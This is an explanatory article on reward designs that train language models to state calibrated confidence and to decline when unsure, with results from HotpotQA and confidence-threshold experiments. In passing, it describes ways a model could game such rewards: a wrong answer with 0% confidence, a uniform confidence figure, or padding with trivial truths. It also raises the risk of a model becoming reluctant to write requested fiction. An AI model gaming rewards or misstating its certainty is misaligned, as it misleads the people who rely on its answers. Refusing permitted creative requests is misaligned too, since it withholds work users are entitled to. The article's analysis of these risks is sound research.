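The second term subtracts the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome. If the answer has a probability p of being right and the model states a confidence of q, the average reward is p² − (q − p)². This is highest when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is 30%, the average reward is 0.09 for a stated confidence of 30%, 0.05 for 50% and −0.4 for 100%. When q equals p, the average reward is p², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

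The first term is needed to train the model to answer correctly. If the reward were only −(q − c)², the model could get a perfect score by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods of this kind could be exploited in this way.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages, and removed some of the necessary passages so that the model would sometimes lack information. The table compares the results with those from training with a right-or-wrong reward. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right, so 0 is perfect.

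| Training | HotpotQA: right | HotpotQA: calibration error | Six other tests: right | Six other tests: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| confidence reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The confidence reward lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than a point. It halved the untrained model's calibration error on subjects the model hadn't trained on, but stated confidence was still off by 21 percentage points on average, so an answer of "80% sure" on such a subject can't be taken literally.

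A model could also get a low calibration error by stating 62% confidence for every HotpotQA answer, which would be useless, but the reward discourages this. Suppose the model has a 90% chance of being right on half the questions and a 30% chance on the rest. It gets an average reward of 0.45 if it states these figures and 0.36 if it states 60% every time.

Damani and colleagues also measured how often a randomly chosen right answer had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The figure was 69% on HotpotQA and 68% on the other tests, compared with 50%, no better than chance, for the model trained on the right-or-wrong reward. So the stated confidence was informative but far from reliable. On new subjects, the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted each other.

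Reasoning about uncertainty also makes replies longer. On HotpotQA, they averaged 249 tokens, compared with 92 under the right-or-wrong reward. When the researchers told the trained model to skip this reasoning, replies shrank to 113 tokens and calibration error rose to 0.09, still much lower than the 0.37 of the model trained on the right-or-wrong reward.

### Adjusting caution to the request

A fixed penalty builds one level of caution into the model. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) suggests a penalty of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis, but the same chatbot may have to do both. A developer could instead train one model to follow a confidence threshold in the prompt, such as "answer only if you are at least 90% sure".

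An earlier attempt at this failed because the model declined about as often whatever the target was. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to a step in the training calculation. The usual method subtracts the group's average score from each reply's score, then divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. Suppose half the replies in a group are wrong and half abstain. The adjusted scores are then −1 for the wrong replies and 1 for the abstentions, whether the penalty for a wrong reply is 1 or 9 (the penalty for a 90% target). The larger penalty has no effect in such a group.

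He and colleagues removed the division. The large penalties at high targets then made training unstable, so they gradually scaled down the rewards for those targets during training. This scales the rewards for right and wrong answers equally, so it doesn't change when answering has a positive expected reward.

Across eight tests, raising the accuracy target from 10% to 90% made the trained 4-billion-parameter model decline about 49% of questions, up from about 19%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% requested. On competition mathematics, the model adjusted smoothly to small changes in the target, and at low targets it mostly withheld wrong answers before right ones.

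It did much worse on obscure facts. He and colleagues scored models so that right answers gained points, wrong ones lost points and abstentions scored zero. Averaged over all targets, their 30-billion-parameter model scored −0.13 on SimpleQA Verified, so declining every question would have scored higher. Training with the right-or-wrong reward led to a score of −0.31. They suggest that when errors come from missing facts, there are few answerable questions to separate from the rest. That explains why the model gets few answers right, but not why it doesn't decline more often. The training questions came from mathematics and HotpotQA, so the model may not have learned to recognise when it lacks an obscure fact.

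### Longer answers

These experiments mostly graded short answers. Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge that their advice to remove unknown facts from training needs testing on longer texts, where it is harder to decide which facts the model already knows.

One way to extend the penalty to a profile would be to score each claim 1 if it is true, −1 if it is false and 0 if the model leaves it out. Suppose the model could include ten claims that each have a 95% chance of being true and ten colourful details that each have a 30% chance. The first ten would earn 9 points on average, and adding the colourful details would reduce the total to 5, so the model would learn to leave those details out.

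But the model could also learn to pad the profile with obvious truths, since "A bridge connects two places" scores nearly a full point. Metaphors would score nothing because they are neither true nor false. The developer would need a second score for the quality of the writing, and its judge might prefer the invented details if it couldn't check them. The model would then face the conflict between vividness and accuracy again, this time during training.

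### What laboratories disclose

A published hallucination rate doesn't show how a laboratory achieved it. The fall in GPT-6 Astra's rate on AA-Omniscience, for example, could be due to a training penalty for errors, greater knowledge or both.

According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta fine-tuned Llama 3, an older model, on examples chosen to match what it had learned in pretraining. OpenAI's published guidance ranks answers, abstentions and errors in the same order as *TruthRL*, but it describes the behaviour OpenAI wants, not the rewards it uses in training.

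Many of Wei's co-authors work at Meta, and several of He's work at ByteDance. Their experiments used open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters and don't show whether either company trains its commercial models this way.

### Requests for invention

A model that learns to decline when it lacks facts might also become reluctant to invent them when asked for fiction. Wei, Damani, He and their colleagues tested factual questions, mathematics and science, but not fiction, so their results don't show whether this happens. The GSM8K result is a reason to check, because training on factual questions changed how the model handled a very different task.

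The risk depends partly on what the developer rewards. A grader that fact-checked a short story would count an invented character as an error. To avoid this, a developer could train the model on different kinds of requests about the same subject, such as an engineer. The reward would allow invention in a short story about her, penalise invented events in a factual profile, and penalise them only outside the imaginary scene in a profile that includes one labelled as such.

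The results of He et al. suggest that one model could learn such distinctions, since their model learned to change its behaviour in response to a number in the prompt. The earlier failed attempt shows that mentioning the distinction in the prompt isn't enough, because the training calculation must also preserve the difference in reward. A model could probably learn to treat "short story" and "biography" differently, since they are fairly clear signals.

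A bedtime story about Marie Curie is harder, because the request doesn't specify which parts should be true. People labelling the training examples might disagree about whether an invented conversation is acceptable, and the model would then learn from inconsistent rewards. A developer could reward the model for telling the parent which parts it made up, but this would miss confident errors, just as asking the model in a prompt to mark its inventions does.
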